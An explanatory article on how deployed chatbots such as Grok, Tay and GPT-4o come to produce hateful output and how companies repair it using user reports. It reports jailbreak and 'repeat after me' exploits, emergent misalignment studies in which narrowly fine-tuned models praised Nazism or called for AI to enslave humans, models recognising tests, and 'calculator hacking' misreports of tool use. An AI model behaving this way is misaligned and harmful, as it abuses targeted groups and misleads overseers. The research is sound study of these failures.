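# Hateful and abusive output from deployed chatbots, and repair after public failures using user reports

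## What a public chatbot failure is and which parts of the system can be changed

xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X in July 2025. xAI then credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it "quickly identify and update the model", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. What did xAI update, and did the update help?

The answer depends on what "the model" means. A chatbot such as Grok, ChatGPT or Claude has a large language model at its centre: a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and whose learned behaviour sits in billions of numbers, its weights. Around the model its makers put other software, such as standing instructions, a search tool, filters, and the page or feed where replies appear. An engineer can alter much of that software in an afternoon without touching a single weight,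 and the word "update" can cover either sort of change. (xAI has since merged into SpaceX and now goes by SpaceXAI. It released a newer model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).)

### Harmful output

Harmful output is chatbot text that demeans, threatens or harasses people, especially for their religion, ethnicity or other group membership. It arises in three ways, which differ in what the user did beforehand.

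Sometimes the chatbot produces hateful text that nobody asked for. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) call the generation of harmful content the "instigator effect", or Tay effect, after a chatbot that Microsoft launched and withdrew in 2016. Their label also covers output that users deliberately provoke, which is better treated separately.

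A goaded chatbot produces hateful text because a user tried to make it do so. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attempts succeed. They sent nine models six prompts about each of 34 identity groups, and half of the prompts were negative. They sent the prompts first plainly and then inside two "jailbreaks", wordings designed to get round a model's training. Another language model labelled the output as hateful in about 13 percent of the plain attempts and 39 percent of the jailbroken ones. Three of OpenAI's models produced no hateful text, while a small open model from the French company Mistral produced it in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts.

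In the remaining case, the chatbot repeats or endorses what a user supplied. Dinan and colleagues call this the "yea-sayer effect" and point out that the reply may look harmless on its own, since "I agree with you!" is abusive only as an answer to something abusive. In a clearer example from August 2026, users of X got Grok to repeat claims they had written into their own profiles, including a baseless accusation that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had committed a crime, and a call to kill him. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported this in *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026).

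People often dispute which case a failure belongs to, and the company has a stake in the answer. Musk attributed the July 2025 posts to goading by users, saying Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". But a few days later xAI blamed lines in Grok's standing instructions, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

### Why definitions of hate speech differ

No single standard settles whether a reply is hateful. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers any communication using "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people on the basis of who they are, and adds that international human rights law has no universal definition. The UN's definition is deliberately broader than incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which that law prohibits. A code of conduct between the European Commission and technology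 companies is much narrower. As quoted in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), it covers public incitement to violence or hatred, and lists groups defined by race, religion and national origin but not by gender, sexual orientation or disability.

*HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of 14 countries, the policies of 14 social media platforms and 38 research datasets. Every country except the United States regulated hate speech, but only 43 percent had a definition for online speech. Four of the platforms, including TikTok and WhatsApp, had no strict definition. Researchers had checked their definition against national law in only 16 percent of the papers behind the datasets. This matters because developers use such datasets to train and test filters.

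Part of the disagreement is about what makes speech hateful. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) distinguishes definitions based on the speaker's intention, the content and form of the words, or the effect on the victim. Intention is hard to apply to a chatbot, so in practice companies and raters judge content and effect.

Companies' filters differ just as much. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems, which score text from 0 to 1, on hundreds of thousands of hateful sentences made by attaching the same hostile phrases to 125 groups. The average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Some of that gap may only reflect different scales, which a company can correct for by choosing a different cut-off. Different scales less easily explain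 how the systems treated slurs. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, two of the systems marked a sentence as harmful whenever it contained a slur, even when the sentence praised the group, while others rated sentences by their overall sentiment.

The raters who judge sample replies are also part of the system, and they can disagree about what is unsafe. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes an exchange in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 25 White raters, 36 percent called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. These groups are small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect given the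 history of lynching. Experts and ordinary raters also disagree. In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), experts marked 30 percent of 350 conversations as unsafe that the crowd had marked safe, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. A company that waits for most of its users to object will therefore miss many problems that experts would catch.

### One reply, part by part

Suppose a user of a social network tags a chatbot under a news story about bank fraud and asks what the accused have in common. The chatbot replies publicly with a slur against their religion. Six parts of the system contributed to that reply.

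The base model is the model after its first training on a very large body of text, before anyone has trained it to behave as an assistant. That text contains slurs, so the base model can produce them. Only the developer can change the base model, and making a new one takes months.

Post-training shapes the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the model on ideal answers, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scores can come from a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to predict whether people would judge a reply good or bad. Post-training should have made the slur very unlikely. The developer can change this stage too. A small round can take days, while a full update, including testing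 before release, takes weeks or months. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The operator runs the service and may be the developer or a business that rents the model. If the prompt tells the chatbot to be blunt and match the tone of the thread, the slur becomes more likely. Changing the prompt takes minutes because it only requires editing a text file. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and their history. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and was revised in January 2026, though the model's name stayed the same.

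The next part is the conversation, along with any text that the system retrieves. The software joins the system prompt, the news story, the thread below it, the user's question and perhaps some search results into one long text, which the model uses to compute its reply. Users and strangers on the web write most of this material. The operator controls only what gets included, and can block a source within hours. In July 2025, xAI gave an example, which MediaPost reported in *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A fault of this kind can appear or vanish when a web page changes, even if the company does nothing.

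An output filter is a separate program, usually a trained classifier, that blocks or replaces a reply before the user sees it. The operator can change its cut-off in minutes, but training a better classifier takes days or weeks. In its July statement, xAI also mentioned action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter, but xAI did not name the mechanism in the statement.

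Publication is the last part of the system that can be changed. Anyone can read a slur posted on a social network, while only one person reads it in a private chat, and copies remain after the original post is deleted. The operator can delete posts or turn off public replies in minutes, but only once it knows there is a problem. In July 2025, the faulty change had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

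| Part | Who controls it | Rough time for a change | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Months | Yes |
| Post-training | Developer | Days to months | Yes |
| System prompt | Operator | Minutes | No |
| Conversation and retrieved text | Users and outside writers; operator sets what gets in | Every message; hours to block a source | No |
| Output filter | Operator | Minutes for a cut-off, days or weeks for a new classifier | No |
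| Publication | Operator | Minutes | No |

### Terms for faults and repairs

A quick repair is a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged, such as adding a line to the system prompt that forbids comments on surnames. Retraining is any change to the weights after release, from a small round of fine-tuning (further training on a limited set of examples, such as a few thousand corrected replies) to a new base model. Going back to an earlier version fits neither term well, because it changes which weights are in use but involves no training.

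In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on the Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. The episode was a regression, meaning that behaviour was acceptable before an update and worse after it. It also exposed a blind spot, a kind of input on which a model fails but which its developer's tests did not reveal. OpenAI, which used the same term, had no test for flattery in its pre-release checks.

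A user flag is a user's report that a particular reply was bad, made with a button, a form or a public complaint. Pressing the thumbs-down under a ChatGPT reply is a flag, and so is posting a screenshot of a chatbot reply that contains a slur.

Precision and recall measure how well flags, or a filter, pick out bad replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that get flagged. Becker and colleagues had the model GPT-5-mini sort texts that people had already labelled. Of every 100 texts the model called hateful, about 82 were hateful by the human labels (a precision of 0.817). It caught about 92 of every 100 texts that people had labelled hateful (a recall of 0.918).

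Precision depends heavily on how common the bad replies are. Nearly half of those texts were hateful, and GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 748 of the about 4,200 harmless ones, or 18 percent. If it had the same error rates on a million replies, of which one in a thousand was hateful, it would catch 918 of the 1,000 hateful replies and raise about 178,000 false alarms, a precision of half a percent. Real traffic would produce fewer false alarms, because the test texts all concerned identity groups and most conversations do not, but a sorter that does well on a balanced test can still overwhelm its users with false alarms in ordinary conversation.

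### The practice in five steps

What xAI described in one sentence is a sequence, and it can fail at any point.

1. Bad output: the chatbot produces harmful text and somebody reads it.
2. Report: a reader flags the reply, inside the product or in public. Many readers do neither.
3. Sorting: staff or software discard mistaken and malicious reports, group the rest, and work out which part of the system was at fault.
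4. Change: the company makes a quick repair, retrains the model, or does one and later the other.
5. Check: the company tests whether the fault has gone, whether close variants of it have gone as well, and whether the change has caused a regression somewhere else.

Outsiders can see the bad output and the public complaints. The later steps mostly happen inside the company, so legislators have had to ask about them. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the office of Senator Hickenlooper, asked xAI what checks it had introduced after an earlier failure that May, and whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. Even a company that answered in full could give only limited assurance about the fifth step. Dinan and colleagues, who published a set of such tests for chatbots, caution that tests can show whether particular errors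 are present but cannot prove that no errors remain.

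## How a deployed chatbot comes to produce hateful text

Several causes could have combined to produce the slur in the bank-fraud example, and removing any one of them might have made the reply harmless. This section describes the causes in the order they enter the system, from the base model's data to users who provoke a chatbot on purpose.

### Hateful text in the base model's data

A base model learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Given "The new neighbours are", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If an insult follows such a phrase once in a hundred cases, the model gets the lowest average penalty by giving the insult a probability of 1 percent. A probability of zero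 would make the penalty infinite the first time the insult appeared. Training on text that contains hate therefore rewards a model for predicting hate accurately. When the finished model writes, software usually picks each word at random according to these probabilities, so it eventually picks the insult.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened in the models of the time. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and had each of five models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective, Google's classifier for rude or disrespectful comments, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. This category is wider than harmful output because it includes ordinary rudeness.

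Even among harmless openings, 44 to 60 percent led the models to write something toxic at least once in 25 tries. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it was 48 percent. If every continuation had the same chance p of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.48, which gives a rate of about 2.6 percent per try. The true average is somewhat higher because some openings are riskier than others. That is still far too high for a public service. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a later model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications.

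Some prompts led every model to produce toxic text. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others looked harmless and ended just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase, where an insult is a plausible next word.

Gehman and colleagues also examined the models' training data. Perspective rated about 4.3 percent of GPT-2's training documents as toxic, or roughly 340,000 of 8 million, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 4,000 of the documents had been shared on WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit banned.

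Besides finding toxic text in the data, the same paper reports an experiment that comes close to proving that such text causes toxic output. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text fell from 48 to 23 percent. Training it on toxic documents instead raised the share to 77 percent. Blocking a list of slurs and swear words lowered it only to 43 percent, presumably because a model can be abusive without using any of them.

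These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because the five models had no post-training as assistants and nobody would release one as a public chatbot today. Perspective's scores are also imperfect. They matched the researchers' own verdicts on 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority. The clean results of three OpenAI models in Becker and colleagues' test suggest that post-training can suppress much of what the base model learned, but whether it removes the capacity to produce hateful text is harder to answer.

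### Post-training that teaches an unwanted character

Post-training can also make a model worse, as OpenAI's flattery update did. Shortly before that update, researchers found that a small amount of bad training could make GPT-4o openly hostile, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a finding the researchers first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. Then they asked the model unrelated open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. With the newer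 GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Some answers recommended having a husband killed or called for AI to enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The percentages count all misaligned answers, not just hateful ones.

Control experiments narrow down the reason. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code alone is not the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not become broadly hostile. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class, and it did not produce similar hostility either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because the assistant in the original data sabotages someone who trusts it and the model generalises from that sort of assistant.

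OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. The team got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. They also got it through reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and never sees a bad example written by someone else. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

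Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Researchers can test a feature by steering, which means replacing the model's internal state h with h + αw, where w is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made that model behave better.

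The villainous character that a chatbot can adopt after bad post-training seems to come from the base model's data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. Models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. Steering one model with a single feature raised the rate to 62 percent, while randomly chosen features, tested on the other three models, almost never had an effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found fictional villains, stories of domination, and a good deal of sarcastic political writing. On this account, the base model has already learned to portray villains,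 and bad post-training leads the assistant to behave like one. The search cannot prove this, because the documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' real training data.

A few bad examples in a large training set are unlikely to cause this by themselves. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably produce the effect by training on the web documents themselves. Their best attempt gave 4.6 percent misaligned answers, and a third of all answers were incoherent. When they used new questions and answers that a language model had written on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4 percent and the answers stayed mostly coherent. Wang and colleagues also found little clear effect from human-written data. Betley and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad code and found that at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure to produce the effect. A systematically bad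 training set is more dangerous, especially if a model wrote it, and a reward that favours bad answers could have the same effect.

A developer who checks only a handful of ordinary questions could also miss the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the hostility appears unevenly across test questions. Betley and colleagues saw more of it when a question's format resembled that of the training data.

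### Instructions that ask for provocation or a matching tone

A system prompt is part of the text that the model continues, and post-training has taught the model to follow it. An operator who asks for provocative replies in the system prompt therefore makes them more likely in every conversation. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines of instructions.

An instruction to match the user's tone is less obviously risky, because its effect depends on the user. It does no harm in a polite conversation, but when the chatbot replies to an abusive post, it amounts to a request for abuse. An operator who tests the instruction only on polite conversations will miss this risk.

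Instructions can also assign the model a character. Vetter and colleagues cite research in which a villain's name was enough to make models behave like that villain, and other research in which safety training kept models from playing evil characters convincingly. The model's behavior therefore depends on how strongly its post-training limits the effect of the instruction.

An instruction given to one model can affect another model trained on its output. Betley and colleagues used a system prompt to make GPT-4o "evil and misaligned" and asked it only to continue sequences of numbers. Its answers often contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers deleted the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on about 15,000 of these sequences. The copy gave misaligned answers to questions in plain English, most often when the questions were worded like the number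 tasks. Copies trained on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with a friendly instruction, or with none, gave almost no such answers.

Deleting a bad line from a system prompt is a quick repair, but if the company has meanwhile collected the chatbot's replies as training data, the line's effect could remain in the next model's weights.

Even an instruction that has nothing to do with character can change how a chatbot behaves. When Betley and colleagues told the model trained on insecure code to answer in JSON, a common data format, it gave more misaligned answers than before. An operator can therefore expose a hidden fault with a change that looks purely technical. The finding does not show that a format instruction would harm a model without such a fault, because this one was already misaligned.

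Instructions had much less effect on older models. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 to associate a label with non-toxic text, then put that label before every opening. The share of harmless openings that led to toxic text fell only from 48 to 44 percent. Today's assistants follow instructions far more closely, so a system prompt has more effect on them, whether helpful or harmful.

### Conversation and retrieved text that the model continues in kind

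A model trained to continue text tends to keep the text's tone. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, 82 to 90 percent of toxic openings, depending on the model, led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries. For GPT-2 the figure was 88 percent, which by the same calculation as before means at least 8 percent per try, about three times the rate for harmless openings. In *GLaM*, a much larger model also produced more toxic continuations as the openings became more toxic.

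Human writers seem to behave differently. In the original sentences, the toxicity of the first half was almost unrelated to that of the second (a correlation of −0.08). But the comparison is biased against the models, because Gehman and colleagues picked the sentences by their overall toxicity score, so a toxic sentence with a harmless first half had to have a toxic second half.

A chatbot writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. One abusive reply can therefore lead to another, and the conversation can get steadily worse without any new provocation. Examples in the conversation can also have some of the same effects as training. Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Afonin and colleagues produced broad misalignment by placing narrow examples of bad behavior in the prompt, without changing the weights.

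Retrieved text has the same effect, and the user may never see it. Strangers wrote both the "MechaHitler" meme and the profile claims that Grok repeated, and xAI's software added them to the model's input. Post-training can teach a model to report on such material or ignore it, but it has to counteract the base model's tendency to continue text in the same vein.

### Users who set out to provoke the chatbot

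People abused chatbots long before large language models existed. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) cites earlier studies in which users were regularly rude to chatbots, swore at them and tried to dominate them. A company that releases a chatbot to the public should expect the same behavior.

Provocation mostly works through the other causes. For instance, a user can give the model hostile text to continue or a nasty character to play. The jailbreaks that Becker and colleagues tried roughly tripled the share of hateful output.

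Even a chatbot that rarely produces hateful text is also likely to do so when many people try to provoke it. Suppose a chatbot resists all but one in 1,000 attempts, and 5,000 people try once each. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent. If someone who succeeds posts a screenshot and nobody posts the refusals, the screenshot is evidence of a fault but is little help in judging how common the fault is.

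### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016, as an experiment in conversation and as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to Neff and Nagy, it used technology from XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot. Tay could store examples of conversations, search them for situations like the current one, and rank the possible answers. It was not a large language model of today's kind. Improvisational comedians supplied some of its material, and its makers wanted it to be unpredictable and have opinions.

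Within hours of its launch, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was praising Hitler, denying the Holocaust and abusing feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 93,000 tweets.

Many of Tay's worst tweets were users' own words, because Tay would repeat whatever followed the command "repeat after me". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a post on the message board 4chan encouraged people to flood Tay with racist and antisemitic language, and they used this command to do it. They could then share a screenshot of Tay's tweet and leave out the command.

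Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after Tay's launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built in filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. Some of the filtering evidently worked, since Tay gave safe, canned answers about certain sensitive topics, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. But Lee said "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability, and he admitted to a critical oversight. Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Lee did not say what the oversight was.

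Users did attack Tay, but the attack worked because of a "repeat after me" function in Microsoft's own product. Davi Ottenheimer's *Repeat After Me* (2016) compares the function to a back door left unlocked. Ottenheimer cites Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, who thought the function was a rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot library. Thomas inferred this from Tay's behaviour without seeing its code. If the inference is right, ordinary quality control would have caught the problem without Microsoft having to foresee any particular abuse.

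Accounts differ on whether Tay learned the abuse or only repeated it. Ottenheimer claims to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated by users. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, gave the more familiar account, in which Tay began by repeating abuse and soon "learned" to produce it without being goaded. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned. Microsoft's own statements gave some support to both accounts. In one, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, the company blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". In another, it said that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

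Users did not dictate all of Tay's hateful tweets. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also reports that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but gives examples that were not. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within the same 15 hours, it also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism.

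But Tay did not necessarily learn the undictated tweets from users. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, and the Hitler remark could have come from there. The contradictory tweets about feminism look more like scraps of other people's conversations than a view Tay had learned. To show learning, someone would have to find a phrase that first reached Tay from a user and later appeared in an unrelated conversation. None of these accounts includes such a case, so learning from users that day remains possible but unproven. The most likely explanation is that users dictated most of the worst tweets and that some of the rest came from the data Tay started with.

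What Microsoft needed to repair depended on how Tay came to produce hateful text. If users were dictating it, Microsoft could delete the one function that let them. If the starting data were at fault, it would have to clean them. If Tay was learning from strangers, it would have to stop or screen that learning.

### Where a repair would have to act

An output filter or switching off publication can block a hateful reply whatever its cause, but neither removes the cause. The table lists the parts of the system that a company would have to change to remove it.

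| Cause | Where a repair would have to act |
|---|---|
| Hateful text in the base model's data | Base model, through different training data; post-training can suppress the effect |
| Post-training that teaches an unwanted character | Post-training, or a return to an earlier version |
| Instructions that ask for provocation or a matching tone | System prompt, and any training data collected while the instructions were live |
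| Conversation or retrieved text continued in kind | The rules for what text the system includes, and post-training |
| Deliberate provocation | Post-training, and any product feature that users exploit |

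## Why companies rely on users to find failures

A company cannot fix any of these causes until somebody notices the harmful output, and when the output is rare, a user is usually the first to notice it. The most basic reason is that the public sends a chatbot far more messages than any test team can.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose each reply is harmful with probability p. As with repeated provocations, the chance that n independent tests produce at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, 100,000 tests reveal a case only about 9.5 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, the company needs about 3 million tests. (As a rule of thumb, n has to be about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.)

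Once released to the public, the same chatbot might write 50 million replies a day, about 50 of them harmful. If users report one harmful reply in a hundred, the first report will arrive after two days on average. The table repeats the calculation for a more common and a rarer failure, with the same illustrative traffic and reporting rate.

| How often a reply is harmful | Tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing one | Harmful replies per day | Average wait for the first report |
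|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 5,000 | Half an hour |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 50 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100 million | About 300 million | 1 every two days | 200 days |

A company can find the most common of these failures itself with a modest test. Almost any test would miss the rarest failure, and even users would take more than six months to report it.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), in which each question has its own probability of producing the bad reply. The difference matters when testers repeat questions. An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that every question carries that risk, or that one question in a million always fails and the rest never do. A company that asks 1,000 different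 questions 100 times each has a 9.5 percent chance of finding a failure in the first case. In the second, its chance is only 0.1 percent, because repeating a question doesn't improve the odds.

Failures in public use are also correlated. A bad instruction or a popular meme can produce hundreds of failures within hours. When that happens, the first report comes much sooner than a long-run average would suggest.

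The other assumption is that the test questions resemble what users will send. If the failure occurs only with a kind of input that no tester tries, p is zero in the tests, and running more of them will not reveal it.

### Inputs that testers do not try

Testers usually write questions meant to be difficult, dangerous or provocative, while users write all sorts of things, often in the middle of long conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this mismatch as a general weakness of safety tests. It adds that a test set may be too narrow, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

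Tests are easy to recognise. The researchers showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The tests covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming, so the figures may differ for tests of hateful output, though a list of slurs followed by "do you agree?" also looks little like ordinary conversation.

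Older research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, helps explain why some blind spots survive careful testing. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of error in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. A "known unknown" is a mistake the model makes with low confidence, which developers can find by checking its low-confidence cases. An "unknown unknown" is a mistake it makes with high confidence, so the same check misses it.

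For example, a model might learn to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn to rely on colour alone. If it does, it will confidently call nearly every white dog a cat. These blind spots come in clusters, so they are easier to search for once somebody has found one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search method on that idea. It sorts inputs into groups with similar features and confidence scores, has a person check a few from each group, and then concentrates on groups where errors turn up, while still sampling the others. In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, the method directed much of the checking to white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training pictures, and little to white cats. But it can only search inputs that the developer already has, so it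 would miss errors on white dogs if the collection contained none.

People can supply inputs that a collection lacks. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, tried this with a classifier that identified web pages containing hate speech. They paid online workers one cent for a basic task and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong, with the largest bonuses for its most confident mistakes. The classifier had misclassified 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted. Student interns using the standard method, which was to check a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores, found errors in only 9 percent of pages. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had been 100 percent confident that the page was harmless.

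The comparison somewhat overstates the workers' success, because they saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and many of their failed attempts may not be counted in the 27 percent. A follow-up analysis gives stronger evidence that they had found something new. A model trained on the errors they found could sort other such errors well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns. That model did poorly on errors from the standard sample, and a model trained on the standard sample's errors did poorly on the workers' finds. The two methods were finding different problems, so a company that used only the standard one would have missed a whole class of mistakes.

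These results apply directly to output filters, which are usually classifiers. They apply more loosely to the chatbot itself, which does not give a confidence score for whether its reply is acceptable. Attenberg and colleagues emphasise that a firm that wrongly passes a hateful page may never find out. A bank, by contrast, eventually learns about a fraudulent card payment because the customer complains. Chatbots partly share the hate-speech problem, since each reply has at least one reader, but that reader has no money at stake and may not bother to complain.

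### Forecasting failures before release

Researchers at AI companies have tried to reduce this dependence on users by predicting failures that are too rare to appear in a test.

A question that a chatbot refuses may still get a harmful answer if someone asks it often enough. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated the chance of a harmful answer for every question in a small test set. The riskiest question in a set of 1,000 is usually worse than the riskiest in a set of 100, and they found that the increase follows a regular curve. To extend the curve, they converted each chance p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of questions.

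Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 questions about making dangerous substances to predict how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a company of trouble, but not to estimate how many users will run into it. They also tested power-seeking choices, but not hateful text. They assumed that the test questions came from the same source as the later ones. This assumption is weakest for the users who cause many public scandals, because people trying to provoke a chatbot change their approach when it fails.

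In OpenAI's method, Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed personal identifiers and the model's last reply, and had the new model write that reply instead. Another model graded the result for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers graded real traffic in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

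When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. For some kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts collected from earlier failures. On those kinds, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent, which is close to chance. A company that turns past user flags into its main safety test can check whether a model still fails on the old cases, but it will learn little about how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

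The new method also has limits. For GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mostly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst prediction, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, typically by more than they differed between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this drift, and they would make any pre-release forecast outdated.

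The method's main weakness is that it usually misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of replies. On a service with 50 million replies a day, a failure just below that threshold would occur nearly 1,500 times a day. They also point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance is again about 9.5 percent.

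Even this form of testing depends on users, because the conversations came from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Rates predicted from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders can use the public data to make a rough check, but OpenAI has better evidence than anyone else about how its models will behave.

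### Cost and speed

Jones and colleagues say that checking forecasts at the scale of real use would be "prohibitively expensive", since it would take millions to billions of queries. OpenAI's study weakens this argument for more common failures, because the company evidently can generate and grade hundreds of thousands of replies. The argument still holds for failures as rare as one in 100 million.

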